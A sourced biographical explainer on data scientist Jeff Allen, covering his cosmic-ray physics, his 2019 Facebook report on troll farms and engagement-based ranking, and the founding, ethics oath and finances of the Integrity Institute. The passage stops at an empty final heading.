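# Jeff Allen: from Facebook data scientist to co-founder of the Integrity Institute

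## Who is Jeff Allen, and what did he do before Facebook?

Jeff Allen is a data scientist and former physicist who worked at Facebook and Instagram from 2016 to 2019. He later co-founded the Integrity Institute, a non-profit think tank and professional community for people who work on abuse and harm on social media, and is its chief research officer. He became more widely known through an October 2019 internal Facebook report on troll farms, which are organised groups that run many pages or accounts to spread provocative content.

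Most of what is public about his early career comes from Allen himself or from organisations he works with. The fullest account is IDDP's *Navigating Data Integrity and Digital Policy* (2023), an interview that the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics at George Washington University published when he became a fellow there. A shorter biography appears in almost the same words on the Integrity Institute's *Jeff Allen* page and on KGI's *Jeff Allen* page (KGI is the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre). For his years in physics there are also papers from the time. Put together, the dates run like this:

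- **2011:** Allen, then a physicist at New York University (NYU), presents a conference paper for the Pierre Auger Collaboration, which studies cosmic rays.
- **2013:** He publishes his last known physics papers in July. The same year he leaves academia and becomes a data scientist at the online publisher About.com.
- **2016:** He joins Facebook's local search team. He later moves to its integrity team, and then to Instagram's.
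- **2019:** He writes the troll farm report in October and leaves the company at the end of the year.
- **2021:** He and a former colleague, Sahar Massachi, start the Integrity Institute and launch it publicly in October.
- **2023:** He becomes a fellow at IDDP.
- **2026:** He still leads the Institute's research, according to the Integrity Institute's *About Us* page as it stood in November.

The biographies also mention work for political organisations and campaigns, but they give no names or dates, so it is not on the list. His title also varies slightly. Tech Policy Press' *Jeff Allen* page lists him as "chief science officer", while the Institute uses "chief research officer".

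### Integrity work and engagement-based ranking

Integrity work means finding and reducing abuse and harm from inside a platform company, often by changing the product's design as well as by removing posts. It overlaps with "trust and safety". *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025) describes the people in that field as those who "develop, oversee, and enforce social media policies and community guidelines". Allen and Massachi discussed how to define integrity work as guests on *Trust in Tech, Episode 3*, part of the Integrity Institute's podcast for people in the trade.

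Design matters because of scale. People upload 34 million videos to TikTok a day, according to the notes for *Battered But Still Hopeful, The Guardians of a Civil Internet*, an episode of the podcast In Reality with Allen as guest. Nobody can watch them all. Suppose a group of pages is stealing other people's videos to win an audience. A moderator can take the videos down one at a time, but the group will post more. An integrity team might instead change the feed so that copied videos reach fewer people, removing the reason to steal them.

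To make a change like that, the team has to work on the ranking system, the software that decides which posts a user sees first. Most large platforms use some form of engagement-based ranking: they order posts by how likely the user is to click, like, comment on or share them. Each time someone opens the app, the system gathers the posts it could show. For each one it estimates the probability of each action by that particular user, from what the user has done before. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which stands for how much the company values that action, and adds up the results:

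score = (weight of a click × chance of a click) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a share × chance of a share)

The post with the highest score goes to the top. In this invented example, Post A is a notice that the town library will open on Sundays, and Post B is an angry claim that the council wants to close the library. The company weights a click at 1, a comment at 5 and a share at 10.

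| | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (Sunday opening) | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.35 |
| Post B (angry claim) | 12% | 6% | 3% | 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.72 |

Post B scores much higher, although this user is more likely to click on Post A. If all three actions have a weight of 1 instead, Post A scores 0.22 and Post B 0.21, so Post A ranks first even though the posts and the user are the same. Whether the claim in Post B is true doesn't affect its score under either set of weights.

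Real systems use many more signals than this, and the mix varies by company. In *Social Media and the Spread of Harmful Content*, a slide talk for a medical audience, Allen (2022) used press reports and company statements to list the main ones. Facebook used likes, reactions, comments and reshares, while TikTok used likes, comments, plays and long viewing. YouTube combined clicks and watch time with user surveys.

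In the same talk, Allen quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, on why this kind of ranking causes trouble. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that wherever the company drew the line on what it allowed, people engaged more with posts that came closer to it, even when they said afterwards that they disliked them. If that is right, a system that ranks posts by engagement will tend to promote some rule-breaking posts that nobody has caught yet, along with posts that barely stay within the rules and so won't be removed.

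### Physics at New York University

Allen's own statements are the only known source for his doctorate. In the 2022 talk he introduced himself as "a doctor but not that kind of doctor (Physics)", and in an interview with WIRED soon after the Institute's launch he called himself "a former physics PhD and an astronomer". No record of a thesis has been found, so its title, its date and the university that awarded the degree are unconfirmed. His profile on the social network Bluesky lists two scientific institutions, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina. His work at the Berkeley laboratory and its dates are not documented.

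The evidence for the Auger connection is much stronger. *The Pierre Auger Observatory II* (Abreu, Aglietta and colleagues, 2011), a set of conference papers from the observatory's research collaboration, lists Jeff Allen as the presenter of one paper and places a J. Allen at NYU. Two years later, a Jeffrey D. Allen of NYU's Center for Cosmology and Particle Physics published with Glennys Farrar, a physicist at the same centre. IDDP places the future Facebook employee in NYU's physics department until 2013, the year the papers stop. The name, department, observatory and dates all match, so this is almost certainly the same man, although no single document states this explicitly.

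He studied a mismatch between real cosmic rays and simulated ones. A cosmic ray is a fast particle from space, usually a proton or a heavier atomic nucleus. The ones Allen studied each carry around 10<sup>19</sup> electronvolts, about the energy of a 100-gram apple after a fall of a metre and a half. When such a particle hits a nucleus in the atmosphere, the fragments hit other nuclei, and a cascade called an air shower spreads towards the ground. The observatory records these showers with a fluorescence detector, which picks up the faint light they cause in the air, and an array of detectors on the ground, which picks up the particles that arrive.

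Those particles include muons, heavier relatives of the electron, and there were more of them than expected. *Measurements of the muonic component of air showers* (2013), the abstract of a symposium talk from NYU, gave three possible reasons. The observatory's estimates of the showers' energy might be wrong, physicists might be wrong about which nuclei make up the cosmic rays, or the simulations might be wrong about what happens when particles collide at such energies.

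Allen and Farrar (2013), in *Testing models of new physics with UHE air shower observations*, argued for the third. The observatory had counted more muons than even simulated iron showers contain. Heavier nuclei produce more muons, but even cosmic rays made mostly of iron would not fully explain that count. The depth in the atmosphere at which showers reach their greatest size was further evidence against iron, because it suggested lighter nuclei.

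The two physicists then altered a standard simulation one property at a time and tracked the muon count and the depth. Raising the number of particles that come out of each collision gave more muons, but the showers peaked too high in the atmosphere before the muon count came close to the right value. Heavier nuclei caused the same problem. Only sending less energy into neutral pions raised the muon count without making the depth wrong. Neutral pions decay into light almost at once, and their energy passes into the part of the shower made of light and electrons, where it produces very few muons.

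Allen and Farrar built four models that reduce the energy that showers lose to neutral pions. In the first, the highest-energy collisions produce few pions of any kind. Farrar and Allen (2013) developed this model in *A new physical phenomenon in ultra-high energy collisions* as what they called a toy model, meant to show that an explanation with protons alone was possible. They reasoned that the new effect had to occur in almost every shower, since the muon signal didn't vary widely between showers, and had to involve a large share of the energy, since the signal needed to rise by 50 to 100%. In the second model, high-energy pions don't decay because the air around them is too dense. The other two models turn some of the pions into other particles, one at all energies and the other only at high energies.

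With some tuning, all four models fitted the observed averages even though they were incompatible, so the averages could not show which was right. Allen and Farrar instead examined how the two measurements vary together from shower to shower. With pion production reduced at all energies, showers that peak deeper have clearly fewer muons. This link is weaker if the reduction occurs only at high energies, and it almost vanishes in the proton-only model. If pions do not decay, the link reverses. In their simulations, 800 showers were enough to tell the models apart, and they thought the observatory could record that many.

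Other physicists disputed parts of the proton-only idea. *"Explosive regime" should dominate collisions of ultra-high energy cosmic rays* (2014) accepts that such collisions create extremely dense matter but argues that Farrar and Allen underestimated how violently it would blow apart. The paper doesn't simulate the full shower, so it couldn't settle the question. The wider problem, now known as the Muon Puzzle, remained unsolved after Allen left the field. Albrecht, Cazon and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the most likely cause is an error in how the models predict which particles come out of high-energy collisions. Allen and Farrar had looked in the same general area, but the review's conclusion doesn't confirm any particular one of their four models.

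### About.com and Google's ranking

About.com, later renamed Dotdash, published practical advice and reference articles and relied heavily on readers who found them through Google. According to IDDP, Allen's job there was to reverse-engineer how Google's search algorithm ranked pages.

IDDP gives no details of his method, but the usual approach is well known. Google keeps its formula secret, so an analyst works from the search results, which anyone can see. The analyst runs a large number of searches, records which pages appear and in what order, and measures any features of those pages that might matter, such as their length, age, loading speed and the number of other sites that link to them. A statistical model then finds which features correlate with a high position, but not which ones cause it. Pages with many links may rank well because of the links, or because they are good pages and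 good pages attract links. So the analyst also runs trials, changing one feature on some of the publisher's own pages, leaving similar pages alone and comparing the results over the following weeks. Google keeps adjusting its system, so a finding can soon be out of date.

Working out Google's rules is like the air-shower work in that only the output of the process is visible, and more than one set of rules may fit it. But physicists' conclusions don't change how air showers behave, whereas publishers who learn what Google favours start making more of it, and Google changes the rules in response.

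That cycle had already produced a line of business before Allen arrived. A WNYC Studios broadcast described "content farms", companies that paid freelancers very little to produce articles and videos on whatever people were typing into Google. The best known, Demand Media, went public in 2011 at a value of more than $1.5 billion. Other firms used links to improve their search rankings. The retailer Overstock.com had reportedly compensated college students for linking to its pages, and contractors for the department store JCPenney had raised its search ranking by illicit means. Matt Cutts, the Google engineer in charge of fighting such tricks, acted against both companies. A Google penalty could cost a company a lot of money.

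In IDDP's words, the job gave Allen an insight into "how platforms create incentives for entire industries". A publisher that depends on advertising needs visits. If most visits come from search, the ranking determines which articles earn money, and editors will eventually commission those articles and drop the others without any instruction from Google.

The same mechanism can also reward good work. Allen told WIRED that one of his favourite examples was Google's search quality team, "at least until 2015 or so", a period that overlaps with his time at About.com. The team wrote guidelines with criteria that an outsider could check, such as whether the publisher says who it is, how much effort went into the page, and whether the text is copied from somewhere else. A publisher that believes Google ranks by these criteria has a business reason to put names on its articles and pay for original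 ones. Allen's praise is one practitioner's view, and content farms also grew up under Google, so publishers must have been responding to other things besides the guidelines.

He still reasoned this way ten years after he took the job. When IDDP asked him in 2023 about articles written by AI, he said that if platforms such as Google and YouTube ranked low-effort AI material highly, outlets that do original reporting would struggle, and online publishing could enter a "death spiral".

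At About.com, Allen had learned what ranking systems reward by trying to get traffic from them. People who want an audience for stolen or invented stories also need to know this, and Allen said in the same interview that bad actors are already "pretty skilled at reverse engineering". When he joined Facebook in 2016, he was hired to work on the local search team, not to deal with abuse.

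## What did he find at Facebook, and why did he leave?

According to IDDP, Allen moved to Facebook's integrity team in the years after the 2016 US election, while two scandals were unfolding. The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-backed organisation, had posed as Americans on social media to influence the election. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Allen later joined Instagram's integrity team, where he worked on content that broke the platform's guidelines.

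The sources differ slightly about the first of these moves. Lawfare's notes for *What Is Integrity in Social Media?*, a podcast episode with Allen and Massachi, place them both on the civic integrity team, while IDDP mentions only "the integrity team". Both could be right, since Facebook had more than one integrity team. The Integrity Institute describes his work at Facebook and Instagram as aligning publishers' incentives with the company's mission statement. He had seen those incentives from the publisher's side at About.com.

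### The 2019 report

Allen wrote his report on troll farms in October 2019, as the last of four papers over about a year and a half. Sydney Business Insights' *Facebook a trolls paradise* gives its title as "How Communities are Exploited on Our Platforms", with a subtitle that presents it as a last look at the farms' pages. A former Facebook employee who had not worked on the research gave the report to MIT Technology Review, which published it in full in September 2021 with an article by reporter Karen Hao. Two web pages reprint much of Hao's article. *Cartoon by Tomas* has the opening, and Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Facebook's fake, troll-farm Christians* has most of the figures.

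Allen counted about 15,000 pages that had mostly US audiences but were run from Kosovo and Macedonia. To compare them with other publishers, he treated them as a single page. Together they reached 140 million US users a month, while Walmart's page, in second place, reached 100 million. Worldwide they reached 360 million users a week, at least 220 million of them outside the United States.

He also broke down the US audience by the group that the pages were aimed at:

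| Pages aimed at | US users reached per month | Share of them who had never followed any of the pages | Combined size compared with other pages for that group | Farm-run pages among the most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audiences | 140 million | 75% | Largest | Not given |
| Christians | 75 million | 95% | Largest, 20 times the next | 15 of the top 15 |
| Black Americans | 30 million | 85% | Largest, 3 times the next | 10 of the top 15 |
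| Native Americans | 400,000 | 90% | Second largest | 4 of the top 12 |
| Women | 60 million | 90% | Fifth largest | Not given |

The groups add up to more than 140 million because one person can see posts from several kinds of page. The last column is the fairest comparison because it compares individual pages with each other, while the rankings by size compare thousands of pages with one.

The monthly figure counts everyone who saw something from the network, so someone who scrolled past one post counts the same as someone who read ten a day. Many of the people counted may have seen very little. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, used data from Meta, Facebook's parent company, on 49 other networks that it had removed. Among study participants who saw anything from those networks in the weeks before the election,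 the networks' posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw.

Some later accounts get Allen's numbers wrong. The most confusing error is in a second article from November 2021, *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation*, where Hao (2021) wrote that the farms had reached "nearly half a million Americans". Hao almost certainly meant "nearly half of all Americans", the phrase in the September article, since 140 million was roughly 43% of the US population of about 328 million. Half a million can't be right because the pages for Black Americans alone reached 30 million, and the November article links to the earlier one under a headline with the 140 million figure.

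Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) attributes the 30 million to a single page, but that was the total for all the troll farms' pages aimed at Black Americans. Sydney Business Insights dates the 140 million to the run-up to the 2016 election, but Allen's figures are for October 2019.

### How a farm gained its reach

To build an audience of Black Americans, a troll farm in Kosovo could search popular Black American pages, Reddit and Twitter for a post that had already spread widely, and copy it. Allen found that Facebook didn't penalise pages for posting unoriginal material, and that a post that had gone viral once would probably do so again.

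A farm that copies only successful posts also avoids much of the guesswork about what will become popular. Menczer (2021), in *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election*, explained that early reactions to a post are a poor guide to its quality, because few people have seen it. A ranking system amplifies those reactions anyway and keeps promoting a bad post once it is popular enough. Most new posts never become that popular.

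The farm then publishes the copy on many of its pages, sometimes dozens. According to Hao, putting the same article on several pages could as much as double the number of users who clicked on it.

Most of those users don't follow the pages. When someone comments on a post or reshares it, Facebook may show it to that person's friends, and engagement-based ranking places it high in their feeds because it draws so many reactions. Allen concluded that "it is our platform that is choosing" to give the farms such reach, rather than users choosing to receive their content.

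Later evidence suggests that users had a larger part in it than that sentence implies. One network that Appel and colleagues studied, a group from Kosovo, used a hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts to post memes and links to copied Fox News material. It reached about 10.5 million US adults on Facebook in 2020 and early 2021, about 7.7 million of them through reshares by accounts outside the group. Users choose what to reshare, although Facebook decides who sees the reshared post and how prominently. In experiments from the same period, removing reshares from the feed and showing posts in chronological order each reduced exposure to deceptive networks. But both changes also made people use Facebook less, and too few participants had seen the networks' posts for the researchers to separate the two effects.

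The last step is to collect the advertising money. Instant Articles, a programme that Facebook launched in 2015, opened a publisher's articles inside the Facebook app. If the publisher joined Facebook's advertising network, Facebook placed adverts in the articles and kept 30% of the revenue. An article that brought in $100 would earn a farm $70, or up to $140 if extra pages doubled the clicks and each click was worth the same. Ad Breaks, a similar programme, paid publishers for adverts in their videos.

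Allen reported that, at one point, as many as 60% of the web domains in Instant Articles used the spammy writing tactics of clickbait farms. That figure is a share of domains, not of readers or payments, and it could include publishers that used these tactics but weren't clickbait farms. According to Allen's report, Facebook responded in the first half of 2019 by checking whether publishers' content was original and no longer paying those whose content mostly wasn't. Hao found that these checks focused on videos and could miss a plagiarised article. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher, told Hao that clickbait operators who appealed could be back in the programme within hours.

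Allen wrote that most of the farms wanted money and posted whatever drew the most engagement. Over time they moved towards misinformation and divisive politics, because such posts did well. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites Allen for a 2019 internal Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system.

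Farms no longer need to copy material, because they can use AI to generate new images, which a check for copied material would not catch. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024) describes spam pages that attract attention with such images and then send people to websites full of adverts. The researchers began to see these images in their own feeds without following any of the pages.

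### The remedy he proposed

According to Allen, Facebook's approach was to watch for known bad actors and stop them when they took up politics. "[W]e have not fundamentally changed the way our platform operates", he wrote. Hao says Allen proposed ranking content by a graph-based measure of authority, which would raise news organisations and other well-regarded pages and lower clickbait. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) calls the proposal "Graph Authority" and compares it with what Google had done for years.

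Neither account includes a formula, but PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, shows how such a measure can work. Each page divides its own authority equally among the pages it links to. With three pages, a standard version of the formula is:

authority = 0.05 + 0.85 × (authority received through links from other pages)

Take a newspaper, a charity and a farm page. The newspaper links to the charity, and the charity links back. The farm links to the newspaper, hoping to look respectable, but nobody links to the farm. This gives three equations:

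- farm = 0.05
- charity = 0.05 + 0.85 × newspaper
- newspaper = 0.05 + 0.85 × (charity + farm)

Solving them gives the newspaper 0.49, the charity 0.46 and the farm 0.05. If the platform now multiplies each page's authority by the predicted engagement of its latest post, the order changes:

| | Predicted engagement | Authority | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Charity | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
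| Farm | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The farm would rank first by a wide margin on engagement alone, but it ranks last once authority is included. Copying a more popular post wouldn't help much, because even a perfect engagement score of 1 would only raise its final score to 0.05.

This simple version is easy to cheat. Suppose the farm opens a second page, and its two pages link only to each other. The basic allowance falls to 0.0375, because four pages now share it, and all four end up with an authority of 0.25, so the farm is again joint first. Search engines have long had to deal with "link farms" of this kind. One defence is to give the basic allowance only to pages that someone has checked. If the newspaper gets all of it, the newspaper scores 0.54, the charity 0.46 and both farm pages zero.

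That defence has drawbacks too. An honest new page that nobody has linked to yet also gets zero. Reputable pages also sometimes share a farm's articles, and each such link would pass some authority to the farm. Hao found that the Union of Concerned Scientists and Women's March Global had circulated articles from a group of pages run partly from Macedonia.

Some evidence supports the general idea of adding signs of quality to the ranking. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. The normal ranking already included some measures of quality. The result doesn't test Allen's measure, but it suggests that removing ranking altogether could make the problem worse.

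Meta has since addressed copying more directly in *Domains with limited original content*, a published ranking guideline that covers links to articles largely copied from other sources. The guideline concerns websites, so it wouldn't cover a copied meme that a farm uploads straight to its page.

### Facebook's reply

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesperson, said in 2021 that the company "had already been investigating these topics" when Allen wrote the report. He said it had since set up teams, developed new policies and taken aggressive action against such networks. Later that year he added that Facebook now penalised pages that pretended to be local to another country or that built an audience on one topic and then switched to another. MIT Technology Review found that five of the troll farm pages in the report were still active shortly before it published the September article.

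David Agranovich, Facebook's director of global threat disruption, objected to how the magazine had described the pages. He wrote on Twitter that they were "financially motivated spammers, not overt influence ops", and that conflating the two didn't help anyone.

Allen largely agreed with him about the motive. Tech.co's *Massive Troll Farms Revealed to Be Operating on Facebook* attributes to the report a passage saying that the owners mainly wanted "to make a fast buck and cause chaos". "Troll farm" is therefore a misleading name for many of these groups, and Hao called them clickbait farms in her November article. The distinction matters in practice because cutting off the advertising money might drive a business away but wouldn't stop a government agency.

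Allen worried that the farms had built huge audiences "for largely unknown purposes", and that anyone else could do the same with the same tactics. He also wrote that there were signs of contact between the farms and the IRA. This is the weakest part of his case, though his wider argument doesn't depend on it. A 2018 BuzzFeed News investigation found that at least one IRA member visited Macedonia around the time the first troll farms appeared there, but it found no concrete evidence of a connection, and Facebook said its own investigations hadn't either.

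Hao answered Agranovich with cases in which the two kinds of operation were hard to tell apart. Twinmark Media, a clickbait farm in the Philippines, switched from celebrity news to promoting Rodrigo Duterte during the 2016 presidential campaign. Former employees told journalists and researchers that they had discovered pro-Duterte posts earned more, though many people assumed that politicians had hired the company. Rio had also seen evidence of a black market in which clickbait operators could sell their pages along with the followers, so a page built for profit could end up with a political owner.

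The data from 2020 broadly support Hao on this point. Of the 49 networks that Appel and colleagues examined, Meta classed 36 as financially motivated and 13 as attempts to manipulate public debate. On Facebook, the financial networks reached 27.7 million US adults and the political networks reached 15.3 million. Both kinds reached people who were older, more conservative and heavier users of Facebook than average. Politics and social issues made up 32% of the financial networks' own posts on Facebook and 65% of the political networks'. But Meta had only included financial networks that posted some US political content, so these figures can't show how much clickbait farms in general post about politics.

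We still don't know whether any of this changed what people believed. Appel and colleagues compared people who had seen posts from two financial networks with people who had not. Most of the differences in political knowledge and attitudes largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for what the people were like beforehand, and they warned against treating the results as proof that the posts had an effect or that they had none.

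### Why he left

The claim that Allen left out of frustration comes from one person, the unnamed former employee who supplied the report. That person said in the September article that Allen had left the same month he finished the report, partly out of frustration that the company's leaders had "effectively ignored" his research. The source hadn't worked on the research, and the article doesn't explain how he or she knew Allen's reasons. Facebook had acted on one part of the problem, the payments to publishers, earlier in 2019, so the complaint makes more sense if it is about the ranking system, which Allen wanted to change.

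Allen declined to comment for that article. The introduction to his 2023 interview with IDDP is the closest published explanation to his own. It says he recognised the harm platforms could do to societies and democracies and left with the idea of an "open-source integrity team", but doesn't mention the report or any dispute with managers. P2P Foundation's *Integrity Institute* quotes an interview in which he said that many integrity workers wonder what it would be like to do the job outside the company. The IDDP explanation is compatible with the unnamed source's, but only the unnamed source connects his departure to how Facebook treated his findings.

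The sources also differ on when he left. The September article gives October 2019, and IDDP gives "the end of 2019", which could loosely include October. IDDP probably got its date from Allen himself, since he had just become a fellow there. He may also have stopped work some weeks before his employment formally ended, but nothing confirms this.

Allen had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Facebook, which Hao gave as the reason he did not comment on his report in November 2021. The agreement's terms aren't public, but in practice it kept him from confirming the report's figures, explaining his methods or answering Agranovich. He could still study Facebook with data available outside the company, as he did for Hao's November article, which examined pages run from Cambodia and Vietnam.

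## How did the Integrity Institute come about, and how has his role in it changed?

When Allen left Facebook, he had in mind an "open-source integrity team". Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and improve, and the team would treat integrity work the same way. People who had learned to reduce abuse inside one company would share their methods with everyone, including small platforms that couldn't afford a large team. It took him about a year to find a partner.

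Little is known about what Allen did in 2020. His Bluesky profile lists the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party at national level, but no other known source mentions the DNC or dates the work. The closest support is his biography on the KGI site, which lists publishers, then platforms, then political organisations and campaigns. His jobs at About.com and Facebook fit that order, so the political work probably came after Facebook, perhaps during the 2020 presidential election. This is a guess, because the biography may not be in chronological order.

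### The founding

Allen's partner was Sahar Massachi, a computer scientist who worked at Facebook from 2016 to 2019, mostly on its civic engagement and civic integrity teams. In the summer of 2020, Massachi became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. He and Allen began talking about an independent organisation in January 2021, according to *A Kinder, Gentler Web*, a profile in the magazine of Brandeis University, where Massachi had studied.

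Accounts differ on whose idea the Integrity Institute was. IDDP says it began as Allen's vision and took shape once he connected with Massachi. In an article on the launch, which P2P Foundation reprints in part, Issie Lapowsky of the news site Protocol writes that Massachi contacted former Facebook integrity workers, including Allen. Allen told Lapowsky that he had been considering something similar for years. Most likely both men had the idea and Massachi did the recruiting.

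Massachi sent potential members a memo on what was wrong with social media and how he would fix it. When people replied that they agreed with 80% of it, he invited them to argue about the other 20% in public. In July 2021 the recruits met at a retreat to work out the Institute's mission. By its launch in October, the Institute had 11 members, who between them had worked for nine platforms. The founders wrote of "dozens of members" in their launch letter, but Massachi later recalled starting with about a dozen volunteers, which fits Lapowsky's count of 11 better.

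The institute launched shortly after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave the press a large collection of the company's internal documents. Allen's troll farm report had also appeared in September. The founders had started work months before either event, but they told Lapowsky that Haugen's disclosures had increased interest in the field.

Allen told IDDP that a turning point came when he and his co-founder first helped a senator's office prepare for a hearing, because it showed them that policymakers wanted to hear from insiders. He gave no date, but the two had already briefed Congress before the launch, so it was probably in 2021.

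Another reason for starting the Integrity Institute, according to an early statement of its purpose, was that the first generation of integrity workers was burning out or leaving the profession, and their knowledge was going with them. This became more pressing when technology companies began cutting jobs in late 2022. Hundreds of integrity workers, "maybe thousands", were laid off, Allen wrote in a letter introducing the institute's report for 2023. Members used the institute's jobs board to look for work, and new members often met old colleagues at their first session.

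### City planners with an oath

In their launch letter, *A note from our Founders*, Allen and Massachi compared social media companies to new cities and integrity workers to city planners. A city can put a police officer on every dangerous street or build speed bumps. The officers are like moderators who take down posts one by one, and the speed bumps are like changes to the product.

One speed bump Massachi suggested to Brandeis was to stop Twitter users from retweeting a retweet. Users could still retweet a post from an account they followed, but a follower who saw it only because of that retweet couldn't retweet it again. Rumours wouldn't travel as far, and nobody at Twitter would have to judge whether each one was true.

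One weakness of the comparison is that planners usually work for a government that residents can vote out, while integrity workers answer to managers whom users didn't choose and who can overrule them. The founders' answer was that integrity workers, like doctors and lawyers, have professional obligations to more people than their immediate clients.

Every member therefore has to affirm the oath on the Integrity Institute's *Mission & Vision* page. Members promise to put the public interest first, tell the truth about their work and protect the weakest people. They must not let partisanship affect what they do, and must not single out one company for a problem the whole industry shares.

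Integrity workers, unlike doctors, have no licence that they can lose for breaking the profession's rules, so the Institute could expel a member but couldn't stop that person from working. The oath also gives members no extra power when a manager rejects a safer design. Massachi later looked beyond professional ethics for a solution. In an interview, IDDP's *Applying Industry Integrity Experience to Tech Reform* (2023), he argued that the companies' power over people needs legitimacy, and that the state will take that power back if they don't earn legitimacy through an open process.

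The oath allows members to take part in party politics as long as they keep it out of their integrity work. But anyone who doubts the Institute's neutrality could fairly point out that Allen lists the DNC on his profile and that Massachi had tested how well outside groups' adverts for Joe Biden worked.

According to the Integrity Institute's *Membership* page, a person normally needs at least six months' experience of integrity work at a platform to join. Dating apps, games and online marketplaces count as well as social media, but experience only as an outside consultant does not. Membership is free, and members keep it when they change jobs or leave the field. They join as individuals, so a Google engineer doesn't represent Google.

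The same page describes the Institute as a neighbourhood café with a workshop attached, where members may help with research or just talk to each other. On the Institute's podcast, *Trust in Tech*, the founders said that growing slowly has benefits because the first members set a group's norms. The Institute still grew quickly, to more than 80 members by its first large funding announcement and 400 by February 2024. Most members don't work on any given project. The Institute's guidance on elections, one of its larger efforts, had just over 30 contributors.

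### What members can and cannot say

Most people who have worked at a platform have signed a nondisclosure agreement, as Allen had. Massachi told Lapowsky that the founders were "resolutely not breaking our NDAs", and the Integrity Institute's confidentiality policy explains how members can help without breaking theirs. They can usually share general opinions, anything they learned before they took the job, and information already public. Unpublished research, rejected products and "technical information of any kind" are likely to cause trouble. The policy's rule of thumb is that information a competitor would find useful is probably confidential. The policy told people to take doubtful cases to Massachi or Allen, who could also make exceptions.

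In a hypothetical case, an engineer's company tested a limit on resharing, found that it reduced false rumours, and dropped it because people used the app less. At the Institute she can argue that platforms should limit resharing. But she can't reveal that her company tried it, how much it helped or why the managers gave it up, so her audience has to trust her judgement without seeing the evidence.

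That trust is easier to justify when people from several companies reach the same conclusion separately. Hendrix (2021) presented this mix of experience as central to the founders' plan in *The Sunday Show*, a podcast episode with both of them. But a mix of experience can't correct for interests that all the members share. Integrity workers at every company stand to gain if platforms spend more on integrity work.

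Insiders can also judge how a proposal would work inside a company. Allen told IDDP that he imagines himself back in his old jobs at Facebook and Instagram and asks whether a policy would have helped him do them. Insiders can also explain documents that others have made public. Massachi said Haugen had exposed "a lot of the knobs in the machine", so people could now discuss what each knob did. The Institute benefits from such leaks, although it won't accept them itself.

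Even then, its members may have to stay silent. According to the policy, information that has become public is probably no longer confidential, but the example given is a product that the company itself has announced. It is less clear whether this applies to leaked information, and Allen stayed silent about his 2019 report even after the press published it.

Current employees also generally may not disparage their employers, according to the policy. Many members will want their next job in the same industry, and the oath discourages them from singling out companies. Harsh criticism of a named platform is therefore more likely to come from former staff or outsiders. There is no known case of the Institute softening a finding for these reasons, but this would be hard to detect.

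### Money and legal form

The founders paid the first costs themselves, and the members worked as volunteers. Massachi put in money from a $50,000 fellowship he won in October 2021. The Integrity Institute later announced that it had received over $1 million since its launch, from the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the campaign group Avaaz and two individual donors, Debra Fine and Martin Schneider.

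Until 1 March 2023 the Institute couldn't receive these donations as an independent charity, because it was a project of Community Partners, a Californian non-profit. Under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an established charity takes in donations for a new project and handles its legal and financial affairs.

Sources differ on when the Institute became a separate legal entity. Brandeis dates its incorporation to September 2021, but the Institute's tax return for 2024, reproduced on the non-profit data site Siviq, gives March 2023. The return is the better evidence because it is the Institute's own filing and its date matches the end of the sponsorship. The Packard Foundation's *Tech Integrity Institute* page records two more grants from 2023, totalling $560,000. "Tech Integrity Institute" is probably the legal name, because the return treats "Integrity Institute" as a trading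 name.

The return also covers the Institute's first two years on its own:

| | March to December 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $3.03 million | $1.04 million |
| Spending | $1.08 million | $1.63 million |
| Surplus or deficit | $1.95 million surplus | $0.59 million deficit |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $1.95 million | $1.35 million |

The two-thirds drop in income probably overstates any loss of support. Under the Institute's accounting method, a charity normally records a multi-year grant in full when the donor commits to it, and the larger Packard grant, of $500,000, was for two years. The 2023 figure may also include money that Community Partners handed over. The deficit was real, however. At the end of 2024 the Institute had about $550,000 that donors hadn't reserved for particular purposes, enough for four months at that year's rate of spending.

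The Integrity Institute's staff page thanks foundations and individuals for letting it work "independent of tech corporate funding". Some of the donors made their fortunes in technology, including Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and Craig Newmark, who founded the advertising site Craigslist. But they gave their own money, which is different from a grant from a platform that the Institute studies. Wafa Ben-Hassine, an Omidyar Network employee, joined the board in 2024, which gave one funder a say in how the organisation was run.

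The claim of independence is harder to assess for paid work. In 2024 the Institute earned $71,211 in service fees, about 7% of its income, and its tax return doesn't identify the customers. On its home page, the Institute now offers commissioned research and lists "corporate teams" among its partners, and it invites sponsors in a notice from after November 2025. It isn't public whether any platform company has paid for research, but if one has, the statement on the staff page would be true only of donations.

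### From two founders to a chief executive

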